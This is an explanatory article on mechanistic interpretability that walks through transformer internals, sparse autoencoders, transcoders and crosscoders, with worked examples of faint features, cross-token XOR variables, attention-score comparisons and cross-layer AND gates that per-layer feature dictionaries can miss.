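# What per-layer feature dictionaries miss: computation spread across layers, attention and token positions

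## Transformers, feature dictionaries and the idea of a global workspace

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called vectors, transforms them layer by layer, and then predicts the next word. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what these unlabelled numbers mean and how the model computes with them. One of its most popular tools is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to express a vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Many of the entries match concepts that people recognise. Researchers usually train each dictionary on one layer and treat each position in the text separately. But a model also computes by moving information between layers and positions, so a dictionary could reconstruct every vector accurately and still miss a process. How much it misses, and whether that could include anything as large as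 a "global workspace", depends on details of how the model works.

### One sentence through a transformer

A decoder-only transformer, the usual design for a language model, processes text from left to right and gives a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The unfinished sentence "Marie lives in Lyon, so she speaks" has seven token positions if we treat each word as one token and ignore the comma.

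The model starts by looking up a vector for each token, called its embedding. This is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it equals the embedding plus everything earlier layers have added. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

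Each layer has an attention part, made of several attention heads, and an MLP part (a multi-layer perceptron). In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, slightly simplified, layer l updates the residual stream at position t like this:

x_mid(l, t) = x_pre(l, t) + sum of the outputs of all heads in layer l

x_pre(l+1, t) = x_mid(l, t) + MLP(x_mid(l, t))

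Only the heads bring in information from other positions. Continuing the sentence after "speaks" requires information from "Lyon", which a head can copy over. At position i the head computes a query, q_i = W_Q x_i. At every position j up to and including i it computes a key, k_j = W_K x_j, and a value, v_j = W_V x_j. A softmax turns the dot products of the query with the keys into positive weights A_ij that add up to one, called the attention pattern. The head then uses these weights to form a weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by an output matrix W_O, and adds the result to the residual stream at position i. If the weight on "Lyon" is 0.9, most of what the head adds at "speaks" is a transformed copy of what was at "Lyon".

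Elhage and colleagues point out that an attention head's operation splits into two separate parts. The query and key matrices (the QK circuit) determine which positions the head attends to, and the value and output matrices (the OV circuit) determine what information it moves from them.

The MLP processes each position separately. It maps the position's vector to a wide layer of neurons, applies a nonlinear function, and maps the result back. In our sentence, an MLP might combine "French city" and "speaks" to make the word "French" more likely. This example is simplified, and a real model may spread the same step over many components. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the residual stream at "speaks" into one score per vocabulary token, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The software running the model picks a token, say "French", and appends it to the text.

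The model now processes "French" at position eight. Nothing at the first seven positions changes, because information only flows forward in the text, so the software can reuse their keys and values. It stores the keys and values of all earlier positions, at all layers, in the key-value cache. In a model with 40 layers of 32 heads, where each head has its own keys and values, every position adds 2 × 40 × 32 = 2,560 vectors to the cache. Many models share keys and values between heads, which lowers the count. The model computes new queries for "French" and uses them to read the cache through attention.

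Two things pass from one step of generation to the next: the chosen token and the cache, which carries far more information. At layer 20, the new token has access to what the model had computed at "Lyon" by layer 20, including conclusions that never appeared as text. But whatever layer 20 itself adds at "Lyon" can reach later tokens only through attention heads above layer 20.

### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

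It is hard to tell what the residual stream at "Lyon" contains by looking at single coordinates or single neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition. If a feature is a direction in activation space that stands for one unit of meaning, a model can store more features than it has dimensions by letting the directions overlap.

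Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect deliberately by training tiny networks to compress twenty synthetic features into five dimensions and then recover them. When the features were dense (nearly always active), a network kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, networks with a ReLU at the output (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero) began to store more than five. At first the extra features came in antipodal pairs, in which one vector is the exact negative of the other. Storing extra features causes interference, because one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours. Sparse features are rarely active at the same time, so interference stays low. *Toy Models of Superposition* says it is very unclear how far these results carry over to real networks, but real networks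 clearly face pressure to represent more features than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues estimated in 2021 that, halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the layers already passed contain about a hundred times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo superposition. In the version of Bricken and colleagues it has an encoder, a decoder and a loss:

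f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

loss = average over training vectors of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

Here x is an activation vector and f holds the feature activations, usually many more numbers than x has. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the columns together form the dictionary. The squared term measures reconstruction error, the part of x that the dictionary does not reconstruct. The penalty, λ times the sum of the activations, pushes most of them to zero.

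An example with two dimensions and three features is small enough to check by hand. Let the directions be (1, 0) for "France", (0.6, 0.8) for "city" and (−0.6, −0.8) for "weekday", with all biases at zero. "City" and "weekday" form an antipodal pair. Let the encoder compute

France = ReLU(x₁ − 0.75x₂), city = ReLU(1.25x₂), weekday = ReLU(−1.25x₂),

where x₁ and x₂ are the coordinates of x. Suppose the activation at "Lyon" is (2.6, 0.8). The encoder gives France = 2, city = 1, weekday = 0, and the decoder returns 2·(1, 0) + 1·(0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8), which is exact. With λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.3, all of it penalty. Using "France" alone at strength 2.6 would leave a squared error of 0.64 and a penalty of 0.26, or 0.90 in total, so the code with two active features is cheaper. Raise λ above 1.6 and the order of these two codes flips. "City" would then vanish into the reconstruction error, though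 the model had stored it perfectly well. And if "city" and "weekday" were ever active together at equal strength, they would cancel, and no encoder could recover either.

Real dictionaries are much bigger. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides separate SAEs, with up to a million features, for three sites in every layer of five models from Gemma 3, Google's open-weight family. Their loss directly penalises the number of active features instead of the sum of activations, with targets between 10 and 150 active features per vector.

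### Transcoders, ablation and patching

A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder architecture as an SAE, and Dunefsky and colleagues stress that only the training objective differs. A transcoder is trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so the squared term becomes ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖², where TC(x) is the transcoder's prediction. Its features therefore describe what the MLP does with a vector, rather than what the vector contains, as an SAE's features do.

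Transcoders make connections between features easier to trace. A transcoder feature's direct contribution to a later one at the same position is its activation times a dot product of two learned vectors, and that dot product is the same for every input. Transcoder features are also about as interpretable as SAE features. In a blind comparison on the 410-million-parameter model Pythia-410M, 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features were judged interpretable.

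It is less clear how much of a transcoder reflects real structure in the MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 open-source transcoders and found that many features are close copies of single MLP neurons. In late layers, these copies make up roughly half of all feature activations, and more in some models. The other features varied more between training runs and did not match the MLP's local input-output behaviour. They also built an alternative from the most active neurons plus a learned linear correction. It reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately than transcoders did but matched the original model's predictions more closely. Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has captured what the model uses, even inside one layer.

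Interventions provide better evidence. In ablation, researchers remove part of an activation and measure what changes downstream. Bricken and colleagues ran the model up to the layer in question, subtracted one feature's direction times its activation, ran the remaining layers, and recorded how the predictions changed. Patching replaces an activation instead of removing it. One could run the model on "Marie lives in Madrid, so she speaks", copy the residual stream at "Madrid" after layer 20, and paste it over the one at "Lyon" in the original run. If the answer changes to "Spanish", heads above layer 20 were still using information from that position. If the answer stays the same, lower heads may already have copied the information to another position. Dunefsky and colleagues caution that a patch on one input shows only what mattered for that input, and that other features might produce the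 same result elsewhere.

### What "per-layer" and "per-position" mean

For a text of T tokens, the SAE objective is a sum of T terms, each involving one activation vector from one layer and that vector's code. No term compares a vector with the one at the previous position, the one at the same position a layer higher, or the model's final output. A per-layer transcoder uses two vectors, the input and output of an MLP, but both come from the same layer and position.

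Shuffling the training vectors therefore leaves the total loss unchanged, and researchers do shuffle them. Bricken and colleagues took 250 tokens from each of 40 million contexts and mixed them so that every batch drew on many texts. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports shuffling activations to keep highly correlated ones out of the same optimisation step. This is sensible engineering, but it discards the order of the tokens.

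Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, turn the observation into a statement about probability. Minimising the SAE loss amounts to finding the most probable codes given the data, where the sparsity penalty plays the part of a negative log prior. Because the penalty is a sum over tokens, the prior is a product over tokens:

P(f₁, …, f_T) ∝ exp(−λR(f₁)) × … × exp(−λR(f_T)),

with R the penalty on one code. The objective thus assumes that the features at each token come independently from one fixed distribution, and the same goes for how many are active. Actual activations look different. In the two models the authors measured, the activations at up to 500 preceding tokens accounted for as much as 80% of the variance of the current one, and the number of dimensions needed to describe an activation grew along the text. A prior is a preference and not a prohibition, so an SAE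 can still end up with codes that are correlated over time. Its objective just gives it no reason to represent the correlation.

Features can also reflect context beyond the current token. By the middle layers, attention has added a good deal of context to every vector, and dictionaries capture it. Bricken and colleagues found hundreds of features for "the", including "the" in physics and "the" in mathematics. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) looked for persistence in ordinary SAE features. After a feature fired, later residual-stream vectors stayed aligned with its direction for a while, and its past activation helped to reconstruct them. This benefit disappeared when the past activations came from shuffled documents. The vectors therefore carry traces of the sequence, but an ordinary dictionary has no unit for "this has been active since the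 last paragraph".

Some newer designs relax the rule. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds a loss term that favours similar high-level features on neighbouring tokens, though *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) observes that the SAE still learns to reproduce individual token states. Luo and colleagues give each feature a state that decays at a learned rate. Designs that work across layers include crosscoders, whose features span several layers at once, and the cross-layer transcoder in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), whose features read at one layer and help to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. These take more compute to train, and per-layer transcoders are still used to trace circuits, for instance in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026).

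### Global workspace theory

Global workspace theory is an account of how information becomes consciously accessible in the brain. Bernard Baars originated it, and Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux later developed neuroscientific versions, according to *J-Space* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The theory holds that the brain consists of many specialised processes that run in parallel, mostly in isolation from one another and outside awareness. These processes share a workspace of limited capacity, and whatever enters it is broadcast to many of them at once. For example, someone who notices a smell of smoke can name it, remember it and change plans because of it, while the muscle control that keeps them upright continues outside awareness. Not all neuroscientists accept the theory.

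In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which argues that the company's Claude models contain representations with several of these functional properties. The paper acknowledges that the architecture differs, because a transformer has no obviously separate input processors and, within a single pass, no recurrent loops through which a workspace could send its contents back.

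Feature dictionaries cannot show broadcast on their own, because broadcast is a relation between components and a dictionary lists the contents of single vectors. Suppose forty components above layer 20 of a model respond to the "France" direction, and an engineer edits the upper weights so that only one still does. On the same texts, the activations at layer 20 don't change, because they depend only on the weights up to that point. An SAE trained on them would be identical, even though the broadcast is gone. The difference is in the weights that read the direction and in the downstream effects of ablating it. An SAE can therefore supply candidates for the contents of a workspace, but researchers have to examine those weights or intervene to show that a candidate reaches many processes.

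## How a process can escape a dictionary that reads every activation

A simple argument suggests that a good enough dictionary cannot miss anything. Suppose the 40-layer model is finishing "Marie lives in Lyon, so she speaks", and a dictionary at layer 20 reconstructs the residual stream almost perfectly at all seven positions. The heads and MLPs in the later layers read only those vectors or vectors computed from them. So any process in those layers that affects the next word must ultimately get its inputs from vectors the dictionary has described.

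### What the complete-state argument proves

Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state the argument formally in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*. They say a transformer has the residual Markov property at layer ℓ if the vectors at that layer, one for each position from 1 to t, determine the next-token probabilities, regardless of how those vectors were produced. The proof is by induction over layers. The heads and the MLP at layer ℓ compute only from these vectors, their positions and frozen weights, so the vectors at layer ℓ determine those at layer ℓ+1, and so on up to the output.

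They also checked it on real models. In SmolLM2-135M, a small open model, they ran the prompt "What language is spoken in France?" and replaced its residual stream at one layer with the one from "What is the capital of Australia?". Whichever of the 30 layers they chose, the model answered "Canberra", with exactly the same output probabilities as for the Australia prompt. This result was nearly guaranteed, because the replacement left nothing of the France prompt to compute with, but the test would have exposed a channel they had overlooked.

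Some circuit research depends on this property. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim report, places SAEs at intervals in the residual stream, which avoids training one for every layer. Every path to the output still crosses each checkpoint. The resulting circuit lists what the stream contains at each checkpoint but doesn't show how the layers in between transform those contents.

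The argument covers only the computation from layer ℓ up to the next-token prediction, so generating more text complicates it. When the model goes on to process "French", its heads at layer 5 read keys and values that layer 5 computed at "Lyon". A dictionary at layer 20 receives the result at the position of "French", but not the keys and values themselves.

The key-value cache is a function of the text and the weights, so it holds no extra information, and software can discard it and compute it again. Qasim and colleagues generated 30 tokens with six models, once with a cache and once without, and got identical tokens. Running without the cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long because earlier work had to be repeated. They also propose replacing the cache with one residual vector per token, which for Gemma 3 4B means storing 5 kilobytes per token instead of 136. But a single vector can serve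 every layer only if it comes from the bottom of the stack, where it is essentially the token's embedding, so recomputing the rest amounts to running the model again.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove an even stronger result in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. They show that different prompts lead to different hidden states, and they found no collisions in billions of tests on six models. The hidden states therefore determine the text, and the text and the weights together determine everything the model computed at any layer. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) adds that the hard part is computing the text efficiently.

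But "determines" is a very weak relation. If a prompt contains the product of two large primes, the activations determine both primes, even if the model has no way of finding them. In this sense every consequence of the text is "in" the activations. A dictionary should have a unit for each thing the model actually works out and uses, and the completeness of the state doesn't guarantee that.

### Features too weak at any one layer

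The most familiar failure is a feature that is real but faint. Suppose it has strength a along a direction that nothing else uses. Under the SAE loss, representing it with activation f costs

(a − f)² + λf,

which is smallest at f = a − λ/2 if that number is positive, and at f = 0 otherwise. With λ = 0.3, any feature weaker than 0.15 gets no unit. Now let eight MLPs in a row each write the same feature at strength 0.1. Eight separate dictionaries, one for each MLP's output, will all drop it. A dictionary that treated the eight outputs as one long vector, with one penalty, would face a single feature of strength √8 × 0.1 ≈ 0.28, and would keep it.

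SAEs on the residual stream do better, because contributions along a shared direction add up there. After the eighth MLP, the feature could have strength 0.8, which is easy to learn. These SAEs still miss the early part of the build-up. McDougall and colleagues give this as a reason that training an SAE on each layer independently can produce an incomplete picture, and crosscoders are one response to the problem.

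Training each layer's SAE separately also causes problems for features strong enough to get their own unit. *SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) points out that a feature with its own unit at one layer may have none at the next, may split into several finer units, or may be absorbed into the unit of a correlated feature. A circuit drawn between the two layers then contains connections that come from how the SAEs were trained, not from the model.

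### A variable held jointly by two tokens

Other processes escape even when every feature is strong and every dictionary is perfect. Let r and s be independent fair coin flips. One token's vector carries r, and a later token's vector carries r XOR s, which is 1 if r and s differ and 0 if they are equal.

| r | s | Earlier token carries r | Later token carries r XOR s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
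| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The earlier token has no information about s, because its bit, r, is independent of s. The later token has none either, because its bit, r XOR s, is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of s. Together, the two bits determine s. In information-theoretic notation, I(r; s) = 0 and I(r XOR s; s) = 0, but I(r, r XOR s; s) = 1 bit.

An SAE could learn one feature for each token's bit and reconstruct both vectors without error, yet neither feature would correlate with s. A linear probe on the two concatenated vectors would also fail, because no weighted sum of the two bits separates the rows with s = 0 from the rows with s = 1. Replacing the later token's bit with a fresh coin flip removes the information about s but leaves the distribution of each individual vector unchanged, so SAE training can't distinguish the two cases.

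This arrangement arises naturally whenever the question is whether two tokens agree, although ordinary training has no obvious reason to reward it as a way of hiding s. Suppose the earlier bit records whether an opening bracket is round or square, and the later bit records the same for the closing bracket. If both types are equally common, neither bracket alone carries any information about whether the two match.

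Many facts about pairs of tokens don't affect the model's computation. A joint variable matters only if some component uses it, which attention heads are well suited to do.

### A comparison inside an attention head

Write each bit as a sign, +1 for 0 and −1 for 1, and put a head at the later token. Its query is the later token's sign, the key at the earlier token is that token's sign, and the weights scale their product by 4. This is a small case of the general form that Qasim and colleagues write down for attention scores, leaving out normalisation and position:

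score(i, j) = h_i M h_jᵀ / √d_head, with M = W_Q W_Kᵀ,

where h_i and h_j are residual vectors written as rows and d_head is the length of a query. The score depends on a product of two vectors, so it can pick up agreement between them, which no sum of separate readings can.

The score is +4 if the signs agree (s = 0) and −4 if they differ (s = 1). If the head's only alternative is a start-of-text token with a score of 0, the softmax gives the earlier token a weight of e⁴/(e⁴ + 1) ≈ 0.98 when s = 0 and e⁻⁴/(e⁻⁴ + 1) ≈ 0.02 when s = 1. The model has computed s, but at this point the result exists only as an attention weight. An SAE trained on residual vectors, queries, keys or values never receives it, because it is not a direction in any of them.

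The effect of the attention weight depends on the values. If the start token's value is zero and the earlier token's value is a constant vector v, the head adds roughly 0.98v or 0.02v, multiplied by its output matrix, to the stream at the later token. From that layer upwards, s lies along a direction, and a dictionary there can learn it. If the earlier token's value instead holds the topic of a quotation, a dictionary above the head may show the topic arriving but have no unit for the match that let it through. If both tokens had the same value, the weight would make no difference. So a comparison that affects behaviour must change some vector, but the comparison itself need not be in one. To find it, researchers have to examine the QK circuit, as methods that decompose attention scores do.

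Interventions can at least reveal that something is missing. Flipping the earlier token's bit changes everything that depends on s, although that bit has no information about s. A researcher who had labelled the feature only by the texts that activate it could not explain the effect.

### Processes that run through the text

The complete-state argument also doesn't cover what happens after the model computes the next-token probabilities. Suppose a user asks a model to pick a colour and write a poem about it, and the model gives "red" and "blue" a probability of 0.5 each. The activations at layer 20 determine those probabilities but not the colour, because software outside the network draws it at random. Once "red" is in the context, later passes read it through attention, and the whole poem depends on it.

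The same holds for a model that solves a long sum by writing down intermediate results. Each pass might involve ordinary features, such as one for copying a digit or another for carrying. But the procedure that produces the answer extends over hundreds of passes, and someone who had explained every vector in every pass would still have to combine those explanations into an account of the procedure.

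### How much the reconstructions leave out

Of these failures, only faint features show up directly in reconstruction error. Researchers usually measure the error in two ways. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the average squared error divided by the variance of the activations:

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²,

where x̄ is the mean activation. The splice cost, also called delta loss, is the rise in the model's prediction loss when x̂ takes the place of x during a forward pass. In Gemma Scope 2 the two measures rank the sites differently. McDougall and colleagues found roughly the same FVU for SAEs on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, but a consistently higher delta loss for the residual stream. That is what the complete-state argument would lead one to expect: an error in one MLP's output leaves the rest of the stream intact, while everything above has to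 work with an error in the stream itself.

FVU can also look far better than it should. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trace this to a few enormous values that many models produce at a few positions and that heads use as a default place to attend to. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, these values put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An SAE reconstructs that direction almost perfectly. If w is its share of the variance, then

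FVU = w · FVU(that direction) + (1 − w) · FVU(everything else),

and when w is close to 1 the second term hardly counts. For Qwen-2.5-7B w is about 0.999. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on it explain 99.96% of the variance and leave 33.0% of the variance in all other directions unexplained. Across their models, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction was between 12% and 33%.

These were modest dictionaries, with four features per dimension, 64 of them active at a time, and five million training vectors from Wikipedia text. Bigger ones should leave less unexplained. The distortion varies a lot between published dictionaries. In Gemma Scope 2, the error outside the dominant direction is typically 2.1 times the reported FVU, while in its predecessor Gemma Scope, in Llama Scope and in OpenAI's dictionaries for GPT-2, the two are nearly equal. For Qwen Scope the typical ratio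 is 98.8, but it falls to about 1.03 without the most extreme 0.8% of activations. A figure for "variance explained" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the data were prepared.

The same dominant direction distorts ablation results. When Delisle and Tan ranked the features of a GPT-2 SAE by how much damage removing them did, 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in an SAE trained from a different random start. SAEs tend to build the dominant direction from several partly aligned features whose other components cancel out, so deleting one feature leaves some of those components uncancelled. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training and added it back afterwards, the SAEs degraded the model by up to 44% less, and the share of top-50 features that recurred across random starts rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. A feature can therefore have a large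 ablation effect just because of how one SAE happened to split a vector among its features.

### What the error consists of

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, showed that much of an SAE's error is predictable from the activation, rather than random noise that would matter little for interpretation. They fitted linear regressions from the activation to the error, using hundreds of SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The regressions predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, and typically 70% to 95% of the variance in its size. Larger SAEs mostly had trouble with the same tokens as smaller ones.

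The predictable, or linear, part of the error shrinks as SAEs get wider, which fits the idea that it contains features they have not learned yet. In the middle layers, with the number of active features fixed, the remaining "nonlinear" part stayed roughly constant as width increased. A better search for which features to activate cut the total error by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear part, and its features were somewhat less interpretable. SAE outputs from the components just before the layer predicted a small part of the nonlinear error, between 4% and 14%.

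*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares SAEs trained on clinical text with the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. It finds that the specialised SAEs leave a smaller error, and that a larger fraction of this error is nonlinear. Some of what general dictionaries miss is therefore ordinary linear structure that they lack the capacity for. The rest could be structure in the model that no sparse sum of directions captures, or something the SAE itself introduces.

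Engels and colleagues tested whether the model uses what ends up in the error by adding either the nonlinear part of the error or the rest of it back to the reconstruction at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Each part recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to its size. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports more mixed results for its own SAE design, in which the model predicts text better from the reconstructions than from the original activations. Most of the error there is orthogonal to the prediction gradient, the direction in which a small change most affects the prediction. Adding this orthogonal part back raised the loss by 0.33, while adding back the small part along the gradient lowered it by 0.111. The SAE had therefore removed some useful information along with a larger amount that made predictions worse.

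None of these tests identifies a missing process. Restoring part of an error can help because that part contains something the model had computed, or merely because the change brings the vector back into the range that later layers normally receive. Engels and colleagues recount a similar case, in which SAE errors at first appeared to do more harm than random changes of the same size, but the gap closed when researchers made the random changes point along the difference between two real activations.

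### Why low error is not enough

Even for the features an SAE has, reconstruction error is a poor guide to how well they account for behaviour. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares six matched SAEs at one site in Gemma 3 1B on three simple tasks, including subject–verb agreement. Reconstruction error, measured as FVU, was almost uncorrelated with how often the features' combined effects pointed the wrong way (correlations between −0.11 and −0.01). A score based on how feature effects combine was a much better predictor, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.43. How well an SAE performs also depends on the test. In *ReSAE* (2026), SAEs designed for intervening on several layers at once were better than standard ones for reading out concepts from a few features, but usually worse for removing an unwanted concept while keeping a useful one.

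Reducing the reconstruction error to zero would not solve the problem for joint variables, comparisons and processes that run through text. A splice test replaces each activation vector with its reconstruction and runs the rest of the model unchanged. In the bracket example, the reconstructions preserve both bits and the original head compares them, so the loss does not change. The dictionary passes without explaining the comparison because the model still performs it. Likewise, a model with perfect reconstructions at every layer would write the same intermediate results in the text and read them back in the same way.

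Zero error is easy to achieve if any form of description is allowed. The prompt and the weights together reproduce every activation exactly, but researchers started with those. Finding the match between two brackets requires a method that considers both positions together or examines the weights connecting them.

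## Features spread across layers, and crosscoders

Several MLPs in different layers may each compute part of a feature at one position, so that the feature exists only after the residual stream adds the parts together. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) calls this cross-layer superposition. It is easy to confuse with the much more ordinary case in which one MLP writes a feature that then stays in the stream.

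### Joint formation and persistence

A direction that one layer writes remains in the residual stream until a later layer cancels it, so separate dictionaries at each layer will learn the same feature repeatedly. Lindsey and colleagues give a hypothetical example with five layers. Features 1 and 2 are present throughout, and the MLPs in the third and fourth layers combine them into feature 3. Per-layer SAEs would need 13 units to describe this, five each for features 1 and 2 and three for feature 3, while an ideal dictionary across layers would need only three. Most of the arrows in the per-layer circuit would connect a feature to its own copy in the next layer.

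Feature 3 in this example is also formed jointly, because two MLPs contribute to it. This is fairly natural in an additive residual stream. If two consecutive MLPs read features from earlier layers and write to the same place for later layers to use, they act almost like one wide MLP split in half. A 40-layer model that needs only a few consecutive steps for some computation has plenty of layers to split each step this way.

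The difference matters for broadcast as well as for dictionaries. Every later layer can read a persistent feature, but anything that reads a jointly formed feature before the last contributing layer has run gets only part of it.

### An AND gate that belongs to no layer

A toy construction shows how far this can go. A network receives many yes-or-no input features, only a few of which are on at a time, and must compute the AND of every pair. With 1,000 inputs there are 499,500 pairs. The obvious design uses one neuron per pair, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise.

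Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, prove that a single MLP can do this with far fewer neurons. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so that it fires when at least two of its inputs are on. To read off "A and B", they average the neurons connected to both A and B. Suppose there are twelve such neurons, two of which are also connected to a third input, C. If A and B are on, all twelve output 1, so the average is 1. If only A is on, the average is 0. If A and C are on, the two shared neurons fire and the average is 2/12, or about 0.17. This interference shrinks as the number of neurons grows. For a fixed tolerance and a fixed limit on how many inputs are on at once, the number of neurons required grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of inputs. The result is asymptotic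 and covers only yes-or-no features.

Nothing here requires the neurons to be in the same layer. In a network made only of MLPs and a residual stream, we can reserve one part of the stream for the inputs and another for the outputs, and then assign each neuron to a random layer. No neuron reads the output part, so the layers can't disturb one another, and the final result is the same as if all the neurons sat in one wide MLP. Let the twelve neurons for "A and B" land in twelve different layers, with the two that are connected to C in the first two. Each adds a twelfth of its activation to the direction for "A and B", which then fills up like this:

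| Inputs on | After layer 1 | After layer 3 | After layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.08 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| A and C | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| A only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After layer 1, the direction has the same value whether B or C accompanies A. If the neuron responsible has ten inputs, it serves 45 pairs, and its activation indicates only that at least two of the ten inputs are on. An SAE trained partway up the stack would receive many partially computed outputs, and one trained after layer 12 would receive the finished outputs but no information about how they were computed. This is worse than the earlier case of eight MLPs that each wrote the same faint feature, because there each layer had at least a weak copy of the whole feature.

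The construction has only one step, so errors do not build up as they can in deeper circuits. *Circuits in Superposition*, a post on packing many small networks into a large one, got the error calculations for several layers wrong. Its sequel, *Circuits in Superposition 2*, changes the construction because the errors in the original grew too large. So networks can compute this way in principle, but trained language models may not. The first attempts to find out looked for features that span layers.

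### One dictionary for all layers

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained a single SAE on the residual stream at every layer. They treated each layer's vector as a separate training example, so all layers shared one set of features. They expected a feature to become active at some layer and stay active in later layers, as it should if the residual stream preserves what earlier layers write.

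Instead, a feature was usually active at only one layer for any given token, and that layer differed from token to token. To measure this, they turned each feature's activations into a probability distribution over layers and computed its variance. A feature that is active only at layer 5 for one token and only at layer 15 for another has a variance of 0 for each token, but 25 when the two are pooled. Across 10 million tokens and several Pythia models, the average pooled variance of a feature was between 54% and 88% of the total variance over all features and tokens. The variance for a single token was roughly 1% to 10% of a feature's pooled variance.

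Part of the explanation is probably that a feature's direction rotates slightly at each layer, so a dictionary with fixed directions needs a different unit for it a few layers up. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for this with the tuned lens, a set of learned maps that translate each layer's vectors into the format of the last layer. Features then spread over somewhat more layers for a single token, but the overall pattern stayed the same. The SAE's design may also contribute, because it keeps only the 32 largest features for each vector. A feature that is still present could drop out of the top 32 as later layers add new features.

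Their SAE could not have found the scattered AND gate, because it encodes one layer's vector at a time. They had started with a design that joined the vectors from all layers into one long vector, and they acknowledge that this might be better suited to cross-layer superposition. They dropped it because a single code for all layers can't show which layer a feature is active in. They also doubted that one code made sense for both early layers, which mostly represent the token itself, and late layers, which can represent much more of the context.

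### How a crosscoder works

The crosscoder takes the route that Lawson and colleagues abandoned. For a token x, let aˡ(x) be the activation vector at layer l. In the version of Lindsey and colleagues, with λ for the strength of the sparsity penalty as before,

f(x) = ReLU( Σ_l W_encˡ aˡ(x) + b_enc )

âˡ(x) = W_decˡ f(x) + b_decˡ

loss = Σ_l ‖aˡ(x) − âˡ(x)‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x) Σ_l ‖W_dec,iˡ‖

The encoder adds up contributions from all layers to get one activation f_i for each feature. Each layer has its own decoder, so the same feature can point in a different direction at every layer. The penalty multiplies a feature's activation by the sum of its decoder norms, which are the lengths of its decoder vectors at each layer. A feature that writes to many layers is therefore penalized more than one that writes to a few.

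This choice has a consequence for faint features. Take again the eight MLPs that each write a feature at strength 0.1, which separate SAEs with λ = 0.3 all drop. Let g be the strength at which a crosscoder reconstructs the feature in each output. Its loss is

8 × [(0.1 − g)² + 0.3g],

which is just eight times the loss of one SAE and has its minimum in the same place, at g = 0. The crosscoder drops the feature too. It would survive if the penalty used the length of the eight decoder vectors joined end to end, which is the earlier case of one long vector with one penalty.

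Lindsey and colleagues used the sum of norms in all their experiments. The sum keeps the loss comparable with that of per-layer SAEs and picks out layer-specific features better, though they note that the joint length gives a better trade-off between error and sparsity over the whole model. Even with the sum, a crosscoder's encoder can combine evidence across layers, which should help when a feature is strong enough to keep but noisy in every layer.

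The equations above describe an "acausal" crosscoder, whose features read from layers above as well as below the ones they reconstruct. In a weakly causal crosscoder, each feature reads from a single layer and writes to that layer and all later ones. Cross-layer transcoders are related but strictly causal, and they predict MLP outputs.

### What the 2024 experiments showed

In a preliminary research note, Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. Each crosscoder feature has an encoder and a decoder vector at all 18 layers, so a crosscoder with F features takes as much compute to train as 18 SAEs with F features each.

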